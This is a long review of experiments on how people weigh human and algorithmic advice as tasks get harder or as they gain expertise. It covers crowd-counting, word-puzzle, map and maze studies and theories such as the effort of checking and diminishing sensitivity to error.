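Researchers who say people rely on advice when a task is hard often cite *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), a working paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore published in a journal the following year. In its two studies, people gave too much weight to advice on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received the advice automatically or had to seek it out.

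Relying more on advice when a question is harder is a mistake unless the difficulty reduces the person's accuracy more than the advisor's. Suppose two equally skilled people guess how much someone weighs from a photograph, and each is typically off by ten pounds. On a harder photograph, both are typically off by thirty. Neither has become the better judge, so it still makes sense to average the two guesses, which means giving the advice a weight of about 0.5.

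In November 2024, Moore wrote that he is unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims. His statement appears in *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Gino account for the data behind their joint papers. Moore believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He says he never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. He also links to a replication that failed to confirm those results.

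None of this proves the original claim false, but the finding is too uncertain to rely on heavily, and other work has drawn on it. Moore also co-wrote *Algorithm appreciation*, which cites the 2007 paper when discussing people's overconfidence in their own judgement. The crowd-counting experiments cite it for the premise that people take more advice on harder tasks, and follow it in deciding which extreme weights to exclude, but they also test the premise with new data.

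### Counting people in photographs

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments with a total of 1,500 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants in the first experiment earned $1.50, plus 50 cents if their final answers were among the most accurate fifth.

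Each participant estimated the number of people in ten pictures of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Five pictures were hard, and the other five were easy versions of the same scenes. The researchers made each easy version by enlarging the bottom left or bottom right quarter of a hard picture to the size of the original. The two versions therefore had similar lighting, camera angle and type of crowd, and differed mainly in the number of people.

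The experiments used the judge-advisor design, and participants gave a confidence rating with each estimate. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and the other half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advice both groups received was actually the true count.

Participants found the hard pictures more difficult, as intended. On average, they were less accurate on them, took longer, and rated their confidence about 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale.

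In the first experiment in Bogert (2021), *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms as Tasks Become More Difficult*, people gave more weight to advice on hard pictures than on easy ones. The expected weights can be calculated from the regression tables. For a first guess of middling accuracy, the weight rose from about 0.36 on easy pictures to 0.50 on hard ones when the advice was labelled as the crowd's, and from about 0.46 to 0.63 when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Difficulty changed the weight more than the label did, and the label's effect was only about 0.03 larger on hard pictures than on easy ones.

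| Experiment | Participants | Rise in weight from easy to hard pictures, both labels together | Extra rise when the label says "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: each person sees one label | 530 | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| 2: each person sees both labels | 514 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| 3: half of the advice is wrong | 456 | 0.160 | 0.037 |

Suppose someone guesses that a picture shows 1,000 people and the advice is 2,000. If the picture is hard, she gives the advice 0.15 more weight, which moves her final answer by 150 people. If the advice comes from an algorithm, the weight rises by another 0.036, which moves her answer by 36 more. The paper's title refers to this additional shift, but most of the increased reliance on advice for hard pictures would occur with any advisor.

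Still, the extra reliance on algorithms is probably real. Each estimate only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (the p-values run from 0.028 to 0.037), and I would be suspicious of a single result like that. But three separate samples gave almost the same estimate. Their average is 0.037, with a standard error of about 0.01, and chance alone would rarely produce an average that far from zero.

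People also gave advice labelled as coming from a crowd more weight on hard pictures, as Gino and Moore had reported for human advice. The experiments do not support the other half of that older claim, that people give advice *too much* weight on hard tasks. In the first two experiments the advice was always exactly right, so the best weight was 1, and average weights were well below 1 even for the algorithm on hard pictures.

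### How far to trust the numbers

Participants in Bogert and colleagues' second experiment probably leaned slightly towards the algorithm on both easy and hard pictures. The researchers conclude that people favoured it only on hard ones, but their tables do not support this. They rely on a coefficient of 0.027, which is too small to be statistically significant. That coefficient is the gap between the labels on easy pictures for someone whose first guess was the *least* accurate of all, because the model also allows the gap to widen as accuracy improves. For a guess of middling accuracy, the gap was about 0.05 on easy pictures and 0.09 on hard ones.

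A more serious problem is that the distance between the first guess and the advice independently affects how much weight people give the advice. Someone's guess may be off by two for a picture of 20 people and by a thousand for a picture of 3,000, so some of the effect of difficulty could be an effect of distance.

The analysis controls for the accuracy of the first guess, and accurate guesses are close to the advice when the advice is the truth. But this control can't remove a difference between easy and hard pictures in how far first guesses are from the advice. The analysis measures accuracy by ranking each guess against other people's guesses at the same picture, so the average rank is the same for every picture.

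Distance is less of a problem for the comparison between the labels, because participants were randomly assigned to a label and both groups should have started about equally far from the truth. Distance might still explain why the label mattered more on hard pictures. When the advice differs from a participant's guess by only two people, her final answer will be nearly the same whether she thinks more highly of algorithms or of crowds.

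Some smaller choices in the analysis could also have changed the size of the effects. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 14 people whose weight never varied because they always ignored the advice or always adopted it. Difficulty had no effect on those people, so excluding them slightly raises the average effect. The researchers also dropped answers where the first guess equalled the advice, which presumably happened more often on pictures of 15 or 20 people. The published formula takes absolute values, which would count a move away from the advice as a move towards it. However, the researchers had a rule for excluding weights below −1, which suggests that their actual calculation kept the sign.

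Participants' confidence seems to account for part of the effect of difficulty. In the first experiment, the effect of difficulty on the weight people gave the crowd's advice falls from 0.132 to 0.081 after controlling for their confidence in their first guess and the number of questions they had already answered. Over the session, people who received the algorithm's advice also became more confident in their first guesses than the other group and spent slightly less time on each problem, although the groups had not differed on the opening question.

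### When half of the advice was wrong

The first two experiments could not show whether people relied only on good advice or on any advice when the pictures were hard. In the third, each participant saw the true count as advice on half the pictures and twice the true count on the other half. The researchers chose doubling after a pilot that also tested advice 50% and 150% too high.

People gave wrong advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. These figures apply only to easy pictures. In their summary, Bogert and colleagues write that people can tell good advice from bad, and they take the larger drop as a sign that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice.

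The model's term for the combination of a hard picture and accurate advice is also large and negative (−0.146). Hard pictures and accurate advice are coded 1, and easy pictures and wrong advice are coded 0, so the coefficients add up. For the crowd on a hard picture, the sum is 0.114 − 0.146 = −0.032.

| Label on the advice | Weight on right advice minus weight on wrong advice, easy pictures | The same, hard pictures |
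|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.114 | −0.032 |
| Algorithm | 0.149 | 0.003 |

So on hard pictures, people gave advice that was double the correct number about as much weight as correct advice. The sums of the coefficients are uncertain, since each coefficient has a standard error between 0.015 and 0.018, but they give no sign that people could tell good advice from bad when the crowd was large. The small difference between the two labels in the last column is an assumption of the model, which has no term that lets difficulty change the algorithm's penalty.

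This is easy to believe, because advice about the hard pictures took much more work to check. Someone who sees 20 people in a picture and reads that there are 40 can count them again, but few people would recount 2,000 to find out whether the right number is 4,000.

The effect of difficulty also depended on whether the advice was right. With the other variables held constant, people gave the crowd's right advice 0.02 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones, and its wrong advice 0.17 more. For the algorithm, the increases were 0.06 and 0.20. Most of the extra reliance on hard pictures in this experiment went to wildly wrong numbers, because people discounted those numbers on easy pictures but not on hard ones. An average across right and wrong advice would show only that people relied more on advice as the task got harder.

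By the same arithmetic, for a first guess of middling accuracy, people gave the algorithm's wrong advice more weight than the crowd's, by about 0.09 on easy pictures and about 0.13 on hard ones. This corrects the claim in the paper's abstract that people disregarded wrong advice more strongly when it came from an algorithm. The weight fell further for the algorithm when the advice was wrong, but it started higher.

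### Word puzzles

People expect computers to be good at counting, so the extra reliance on algorithms might not extend to other tasks. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) used word puzzles instead. Each puzzle gives three words, and the solver has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the answer is "bow". The 154 participants each solved 18 puzzles at three levels of difficulty, which the researchers based on how long earlier solvers had taken.

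Half of the advice was right, and half was tempting but wrong, such as "hair" in the example above, which goes with "cross" and "tie" but not with "rain". Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and others read that it was the consensus of people who had done the task. Participants changed their answer 31% of the time in the algorithm group and 18% in the crowd group. The algorithm group changed more often at every level of difficulty.

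This appears to extend the preference for algorithms to a verbal task, but it does not show that the preference grows with difficulty. The paper compares the two labels within each difficulty level and reports no test of whether the gap between them is wider on the hardest puzzles than on the easier ones.

Much of the gap also comes from the algorithm group having more wrong first answers to change. Based on the published counts, about 59% of first answers, given before people saw any advice, were right in the algorithm group, compared with about 73% in the crowd group. People changed 68% of wrong first answers in the algorithm group and 60% in the crowd group. For right first answers, the figures were 6% and 3%. If the groups had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers, the gap would have been four or five percentage points instead of thirteen.

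Chance may have put weaker solvers in the algorithm group, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard at first. The second explanation would fit the shorter times in the counting experiment. Bogert and colleagues still find a difference between the labels in a regression that controls for whether the first answer was right, so some preference for the algorithm probably remains. But their other main result, that the algorithm group ended up with fewer right answers, is poor evidence of harm because that group started 14 points behind and finished 13 points behind.

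Changed answers are also a less precise measure of reliance than the weight of advice. On a third of the puzzles, participants saw only an estimated probability that their own answer was right, and no alternative answer. On another third, they had to pay ten cents to see any advice. A changed answer might mean that someone followed the advice, or only that they doubted their first answer.

### Searching a map for signs of an epidemic

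*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) used a task in which people never write down a first answer. Participants played investigators in a fictional city with a spreading illness. They had up to ten minutes to search 2,000 social media posts on a map and tag the ones that mentioned symptoms. After the first three tags, a program highlighted ten posts it predicted were relevant, and it updated the selection after every new tag.

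About 36% of the posts were about illness in the easy version, compared with about 9% in the hard version. The analysis covers 392 people, 85 of whom worked without any suggestions. Those 85 tagged a median of 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one, so the hard version was harder.

People with the program's help used its suggestions for 50% of their actions in the easy version and 57% in the hard one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but difficulty explains only about 1.4% of the variation between people. People used the suggestions more in the hard version even though the suggestions were less accurate there, which Ha and colleagues interpret as overreliance. They also point out that the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant rose from 1.45% to 2.97%.

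That reading seems too harsh. Less accurate suggestions can be more useful if the alternative has got worse by a larger factor. Someone clicking at random will find one relevant post in every eleven on the hard map, compared with more than one in three on the easy map. Following the highlights more often on the hard map would therefore be reasonable, even if more of them were useless. The doubling is also hard to interpret, because a program that makes more irrelevant suggestions gives people more chances to accept one. About 97% of the suggestions people accepted in the hard version were still relevant.

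Part of the rise in use could simply reflect the hard map having fewer relevant posts, about 180 compared with about 720 on the easy map. If all ten highlighted posts were relevant, a person who ignored the highlights and tagged relevant posts at random would hit a highlighted one 1.4% of the time on the easy map and 5.6% of the time on the hard one. This difference could account for a couple of the seven percentage points, and for more as people tagged relevant posts and fewer were left.

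Participants rated their trust in the program slightly lower in the hard version, where Ha and colleagues had expected more trust. This also counts against the idea that people think more highly of a program as the work gets harder. Participants still used the program more in the hard version, perhaps because they needed it more. The experiment had no human advisor for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have used a colleague's suggestions more as well.

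### Results that don't fit

Bogert and colleagues acknowledge two earlier papers whose findings conflict with theirs. In one, *Algorithm appreciation*, participants all judged the same photograph, and their reliance on the advice was unrelated to how hard they found the task. This evidence is weak, partly because Logg and colleagues asked about difficulty only after participants had seen the advice and given their final answers. Advice close to a participant's own guess may have made the task seem easier in retrospect.

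The other is a 2020 study of human forecasters by Abeliuk and colleagues, which, as Bogert and colleagues describe it, found that people relied *less* on algorithms as tasks became more difficult. They attribute the disagreement to their own stronger and more precise manipulation of difficulty and their more thorough controls, which may be right. Another possible reason is that the two studies asked different questions. Bogert lists the forecasting study among those that measured reliance on an algorithm with no comparison to human advice. Such a result also reflects people's opinion of *themselves*, so forecasters who see that hard questions defeat the algorithm too might well go back to their own judgement. (The same list includes *Algorithm appreciation*, most of which did compare algorithmic with human advice, so it is not a wholly reliable guide to who measured what.)

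Forecasting can also be hard for a different reason than counting people in a photograph. The number of people in a picture is fixed, and a program that counts well should be nearly as good with 3,000 people as with 30. A forecast can be hard because nobody could know the answer yet, in which case the algorithm has little advantage. People need not respond to both kinds of difficulty in the same way.

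### Difficulty or complexity?

Most of these experiments varied difficulty but not complexity. Every word puzzle had three words and one answer, however long it took to solve. Both versions of the map had 2,000 posts, and the hard version differed only in having fewer posts worth finding.

The crowd pictures come closer to varying complexity in Wood's sense, because a hard picture contains more people, and so more elements to process, than the quarter cut from it. But this is the most basic kind of complexity, since the people in the picture do not move or depend on one another. It is also unclear whether participants considered the people individually. Someone might count 15 people one by one, but with 5,000 they would make a rough guess, which arguably makes the hard picture the simpler task.

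The conference abstract *Trust in algorithmic advice increases with task complexity* (Snijders and Dirne, 2023) refers explicitly to complexity. But its title is about trust rather than use, and the map experiment shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

Mazes may be a better test because enlarging a maze adds both elements and dependence between them. A larger maze has more junctions, and a wrong turn at one changes the value of later ones. Ha and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that made a maze task harder in this way. According to Ha and colleagues, people overrelied on the AI more in the harder mazes, and explanations of its predictions reduced that overreliance. In both the maze and crowd-picture tasks, people followed more wrong advice when the task was too laborious to check. The maze result doesn't show whether they would have followed a person's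 wrong directions just as readily.

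## Why would the difficulty of a task change how advice is used?

People should give advice more weight on a hard question only if the difficulty increases their own error by a larger factor than the advisor's. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might depart from this rule. Most of these would lead people to rely more on advice when a task is hard, but one would lead them to rely less on algorithms.

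### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a person and an advisor estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, her final estimate is (1 − *w*) times her own estimate plus *w* times the advice. The spread of her final errors, measured as a variance (the square of the standard deviation), is then

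(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × advisor's variance

This is smallest when

*w* = own variance / (own variance + advisor's variance)

| Standard deviation of own error | Standard deviation of advisor's error | Best weight on advice | Standard deviation of final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.94 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 28.3 |

The first row could represent an easy question. In the second row, the question is much harder for the person but no harder for the advisor, so she should adopt the advice almost entirely. Averaging the two estimates would give her error a standard deviation of 20.6 instead of 9.7. In the third row, the question is hard for both, so she should average, as on the easy question. If she gave the advice a weight of 0.94, as in the second row, the standard deviation of her error would be 37.7, hardly better than if she ignored the advice.

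The formula holds only if both estimates are unbiased. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, describe the usual model, in which an estimate is the sum of the truth, a systematic bias and a random error. Averaging reduces the random error but can't remove a bias that both estimates share. Advice also helps less if the person and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, although the best weight in the third row is still 0.50. An advisor doesn't have to be an expert to be useful. In one of Yaniv's earlier experiments, people reduced their error by about 20% when they considered the opinion of one fellow student picked at random.

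In practice, people rarely know either variance. They have to guess how wrong they and the advisor are likely to be, and they can misjudge either one. They may also not want to put in the effort.

### Having few reasons of one's own

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. This implies that people should discount advice less on hard questions. Someone who knows almost nothing about a historical event, for example, has few reasons to favor her own guess at its date over the advice.

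Hütter and Ache (2016) tested the account in *Seeking advice* by letting people collect more evidence for the other side. Students at the University of Tübingen estimated the calories in 20 dishes and then saw another person's estimate, which was either close to their own or far from it. In two of the three experiments, they could then ask for as many further estimates as they liked. They asked for slightly more when the first one was far from their own (8.8 versus 7.3 in one experiment and 10.7 versus 9.8 in the other). They also gave the advice more weight when they had collected more of it.

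This fits the idea that people want support for a view before they move towards it. But participants chose how many estimates to collect, and those who were unsure may have both asked for more advice and followed it more. People also gave distant advice more weight than close advice, but in two of the experiments the difference reversed when the analysis included extreme weights.

None of the three experiments varied how hard the task was. Hütter and Ache cite the 2007 paper by Gino and Moore for the claim that difficulty increases reliance, but that paper's data are now in doubt. The first crowd-counting experiment by Bogert and colleagues supports the claim better, and in it confidence seemed to account for part of the effect of difficulty.

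People's confidence tracks their accuracy only loosely, so it doesn't reliably lead them to give advice the right weight. Research going back to the 1970s has found that people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, although part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose the standard deviation of someone's error is 10 on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, but she thinks it is 15 and 25. The advisor's is 10 on both, and she knows this. By the formula, the weight she gives the advice rises from 0.69 on easy questions to 0.86 on hard ones, when it should rise from 0.50 to 0.94.

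Gino and Moore reported the reverse, that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. To produce that pattern, people would also have to misjudge the advisor's accuracy. This is plausible, because they can feel that a question is hard for them but not that it is hard for someone else. If her error and the advisor's both have a standard deviation of 40, but she assumes that the advisor's is still 10, she will give the advice a weight of 0.94 when 0.50 would be best. People do tend to rate themselves below others on hard tasks and above others on easy ones, which suggests that they make this mistake.

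The mistake may be easier to make with an algorithm. A colleague who finds a question hard will often hesitate or say so. Many programs display the answer to a hard question as quickly as the answer to an easy one, and in the same format, so the user gets no hint that this answer is less reliable.

### The effort of checking

People may also follow advice on hard tasks because working out the answer takes too much effort. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed the idea that people choose how to make a decision by trading accuracy against effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to AI advice. A person can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or they can solve the task alone or check the AI's answer. These alternatives take more effort when the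 task is harder, so people should rely on the AI more. But if the answer is easy to check, people should catch more of the AI's errors, even on a hard task.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most experiments it was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the error by following the route.

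Participants who saw only the suggestion overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the large ones. If the published estimates are log-odds, which seems likely given their size, the odds of following a wrong suggestion in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the route as with it.

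The estimated benefit of the highlighted route increased with the size of the maze (0.16, 0.92 and 1.74), as the theory predicts. However, the 95% interval for small mazes (−1.68 to 2.17) is too wide to rule out an effect. The researchers also kept only the small mazes that all six testers solved without help, so there was probably very little overreliance to reduce.

Overreliance increased with maze size, but this doesn't show that effort was the cause. The AI was equally accurate at every size, while people's own accuracy presumably fell, so someone who cared only about being right should also have followed the AI more in larger mazes. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong suggestion as overreliance. Someone who got lost and guessed would pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time even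 if she ignored the advice.

Their fourth experiment is the best test of the effort explanation because it changed the reward but not the mazes. Each of the 114 participants solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often for the larger bonus. On the same reading of the estimates, the odds of following one were about two and a half times as high for one cent as for fifty. A larger bonus doesn't give anyone more information or a better sense of direction, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Some of the overreliance must have come from people not trying as hard as they could. However, each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each bonus level, so the evidence per person is fairly thin.

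Two further experiments changed how hard the explanation was to use. When participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of a highlighted line, overreliance was higher in both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with the suggestion alone. So the information in an explanation did not help unless people could use it easily. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the group with written directions later and did not randomly assign people to the two formats. In the other experiment, 15 people saw the highlighted route turn blue where it crossed a wall. None followed a wrong suggestion, even in the large mazes.

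The last experiment measured how much people valued an easier check. Participants repeatedly chose between getting the suggestion alone for 100 credits and getting it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the lower offer changed with each choice until it settled. They would give up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These preferences were in the predicted direction, but the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

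Together, the experiments are good evidence that the effort needed to check advice matters separately from the difficulty of the task. The same may be true in clinical and monitoring work. The results also fit the third crowd-counting experiment, where people gave less weight to doubled numbers only when the crowd was small enough to recount.

If avoiding effort causes overreliance, making the AI's advice easier to check should reduce overreliance less among people who enjoy hard thinking, because they would check it anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured this trait and found no evidence of this difference in the large mazes. They suggest that those mazes were so laborious that nearly everyone relied on the AI. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, they did find the expected pattern.

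The other result comes from *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Showing them only part of an explanation reduced overreliance, even though it left them more to check themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain similar findings by arguing that forcing people to think makes simply relying on the AI take more effort. This may be true, but a theory can explain almost any result if the effort of relying or of checking can be adjusted after the fact. The bonus experiment is more convincing because the researchers set the benefit themselves and predicted the outcome in advance.

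### Rules of thumb

The effort explanation assumes that people weigh the effort involved against the benefits, even if not consciously. They may instead apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right" or "go with the majority". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can match or beat more complex methods when information is scarce and the future is uncertain, as long as the rule suits the situation.

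"Always follow the program" can be a good rule for a person who is less accurate than the program and can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. The rule fails on questions where the program is inaccurate, and a user who has stopped checking may not notice when one comes up.

People probably use simple rules more on complex tasks, but those rules don't necessarily favour the advisor. Yaniv and Milyavsky studied this by giving people several opinions at once, assuming that more opinions are harder to combine. In their first experiment, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events and then saw two, four or eight estimates by other students. They could earn 25 cents for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

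The students gained a lot from the advice but tended to disregard the opinions furthest from their own, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming. This shortcut simplified a complicated task but favored the students' own opinions. Suppose someone first guesses that an event happened in 1780, and four advisors say 1790, 1850, 1860 and 1870. The average of all five dates is 1830. If she drops the two dates furthest from her own and averages the rest, she gets 1807. If she drops the two furthest from the group's middle value, which include her own, she gets 1860. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that trimming can improve accuracy when people drop the opinions furthest from the consensus, but not when they drop those furthest from their own.

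People could also use a rule that favours algorithms in particular, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic: machines are precise and objective, so their answers are probably right. People have more reason to rely on this rule when they have no other way to judge an answer, so the advantage of labelling advice as an algorithm's rather than a person's should grow as a task gets harder. In the crowd-counting experiments, which are the closest test, that advantage grew only slightly, so the rule, if people used it, made little difference to how they responded to difficulty.

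The rule should also have more influence when a task seems to need precision. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, participants relied on an AI's advice more for medical diagnoses than for football results. The machine heuristic could explain this, but the researchers recruited only in the United Kingdom, partly so that participants would know something about football. Participants may simply have had more reasons of their own for their football predictions. The study also had no human advisor, so we can't tell whether they would also have relied more on a doctor's advice than on a football expert's.

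Believing that machines are precise can also make people less forgiving of their errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that an algorithm should never make mistakes. People who expect this may take any error as evidence that the system is fundamentally inadequate, while excusing a human's error as bad luck. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep such beliefs from affecting their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not telling participants during the main task whether they were right.

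### Gambling on a near-perfect answer

People may use algorithms less for tasks that are hard because the outcome is partly random. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error. The difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger to them than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. They therefore favour whichever method seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer, even if it is worse on average.

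Suppose a model is always off by 20, while a human forecaster is exactly right half of the time and off by 50 the other half. The human's average error is 25, so the model is better on average. But if the penalty people feel is the square root of the error, the model's penalty is √20 = 4.47 every time, and the human's average penalty is lower, at (0 + √50) / 2 = 3.54. The human's average penalty is also lower if the penalty is the error raised to any other power below about 0.76.

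When outcomes are predictable, a good algorithm's forecasts are nearly always close to correct, so there is little to gain by taking a chance on a person's forecast instead. As randomness increases, even the best algorithm makes fewer near-perfect forecasts. So do people, but they may still believe they could get the next one exactly right.

Dietvorst and Bharti tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, people were less likely to choose the best forecaster when outcomes were random than when outcomes followed an equation. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. More participants chose their own forecasts as the task became more uncertain.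 This was true even of people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

This prediction applies even to the best algorithm anyone could build. Nobody can remove the randomness from next quarter's sales or a patient's recovery, so an algorithm may look disappointing in these domains however good it is, and better technology may not solve the problem. The prediction would also explain why an earlier study of human forecasters, as Bogert and colleagues describe it, found less reliance on algorithms as tasks got harder.

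*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies of diminishing sensitivity to error. In one, people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with different results. Their ratings fell by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale when the prediction went from exact to off by one petal, and by less than one point for each additional petal of error.

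In another of the studies, 501 participants saw three numbers and predicted a fourth, which depended on the first three and on chance. After 20 practice rounds alongside a model, they chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus. Half of the participants had a model that was always off by one. The others had a model that was exactly right half the time and off by two the rest of the time. Both models had the same average error and expected bonus, but 51% of those offered the riskier model chose it over their own prediction, compared with 36% of those offered the steady one.

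The difference of 15 percentage points is good evidence that people value exact answers for their own sake. Still, about half of the participants turned down even the riskier model. Their own predictions were off by 1.77 on average during practice, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model, so the wish for a perfect answer is probably only part of why people prefer their own judgement. Both groups faced the same amount of randomness, so the study doesn't test whether uncertainty drives people away from algorithms.

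People don't always prefer the model that makes more perfect predictions. In another study, 92% preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was exactly right on two predictions out of ten and off by four or eight on the rest. This fits moderate diminishing sensitivity. If the penalty for an error is its square root, the steady model has an average penalty of 1 and the erratic one about 1.9. In two other studies, about 87% of people rejected a model designed to avoid large errors. This is weaker evidence of diminishing sensitivity than it seems, because that model also had the larger average error, so even someone who counted every unit of error equally would have rejected it.

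Diminishing sensitivity could also change the best use of advice, because the ideal-weight formula minimises squared error. When someone's beliefs about the answer form a single symmetrical peak, the same final estimate is best for any penalty that grows with the error. But suppose a person has guessed 100, the program says 200, and she thinks each is equally likely to be exactly right. If she compromises on 150, she will be off by 50, and if the penalty is the square root of the error, it will be 7.1. If she picks one of the two numbers, her penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 10, which averages 5. A strong wish to be exactly right should therefore make people ignore advice or adopt it completely. In 49 judge-advisor experiments analysed in 2026, compromise was the most common response, so most people were probably not thinking this way.

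Not all the evidence supports Dietvorst and Bharti. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative survey that found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept. But the survey asked about decisions such as credit scoring, where algorithms differ in how often they are wrong, while Dietvorst and Bharti's theory is about how far off a forecast is. People could show diminishing sensitivity to the size of errors but not to their frequency.

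People may also expect the algorithm to meet a goal that it can't reach. In a study described in another Chicago Booth article, participants who believed that the algorithm would outperform them still preferred human forecasts when they learned that it usually missed their performance goal. On uncertain tasks, any algorithm will miss a demanding goal more often. But in the admissions experiments, people with an easier target were, if anything, less likely to choose the model, which is hard to reconcile with either this explanation or the wish for near-perfect answers.

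*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, suggests another reason for hesitation. Managers may be reluctant to use AI when outcomes are very uncertain, because a decision that was sensible at the time can look wrong afterwards. This reason could also apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to launch a product. Diminishing sensitivity to the size of an error can't explain reluctance there, because a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong.

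## Do people rely less on algorithms in a domain they know well?

People who know a domain well often give algorithmic advice less weight than novices do, but there are too many exceptions to assume this of any particular profession. National security professionals largely ignored an algorithm's advice, while British family doctors moved their estimates more than halfway towards a cancer risk calculator's. In one IT department, the newest and the most experienced staff turned down good recommendations more often than colleagues with a moderate amount of experience.

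*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that experts discount even superior advice, while novices follow poor advice without enough scrutiny.

The smaller a person's own errors, the less weight they should ideally give advice, so a lower weight is not in itself a mistake. To show that experts rely too little on advice, a study has to find that they lost accuracy or rejected correct advice.

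### Baseball fans and security professionals

One of the earliest studies is by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. They offered people a helpful decision rule for a task about baseball and measured their expertise with a questionnaire about the sport. According to Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, the experts used the rule less than the others did and made worse judgements as a result. This suggests that their knowledge did not justify relying on the rule less. However, a simple rule is not quite the same as advice from a program, and the questionnaire measured knowledge of baseball, which people can have without any experience of making predictions.

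In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government, with 301 online participants. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice was the same for everyone, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

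The online participants gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave it equally little weight whether it was labelled as algorithmic or human, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The overall difference between the two groups was fairly large (*d* = 0.60). *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) puts the professionals' weights between 0.15 and 0.30.

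The professionals also gave the advice low weights on two tasks outside their field, the photograph and the Tesla forecast. Logg and colleagues had included these tasks because they expected professionals to feel no special expertise in either. Knowing about geopolitics doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's weight, so something other than domain knowledge must have contributed to their reluctance.

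Several differences between the two groups besides expertise could explain the result. The professionals were older (46 on average, compared with 39), and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the online group. They also entered a raffle for an iPad instead of ten dollars. People whose job is to assess doubtful information may also be wary of any number given without reasons. Familiarity with algorithms is a less likely explanation. People who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was did take less advice, but the two groups barely differed in that certainty, and the analysis controlled for it.

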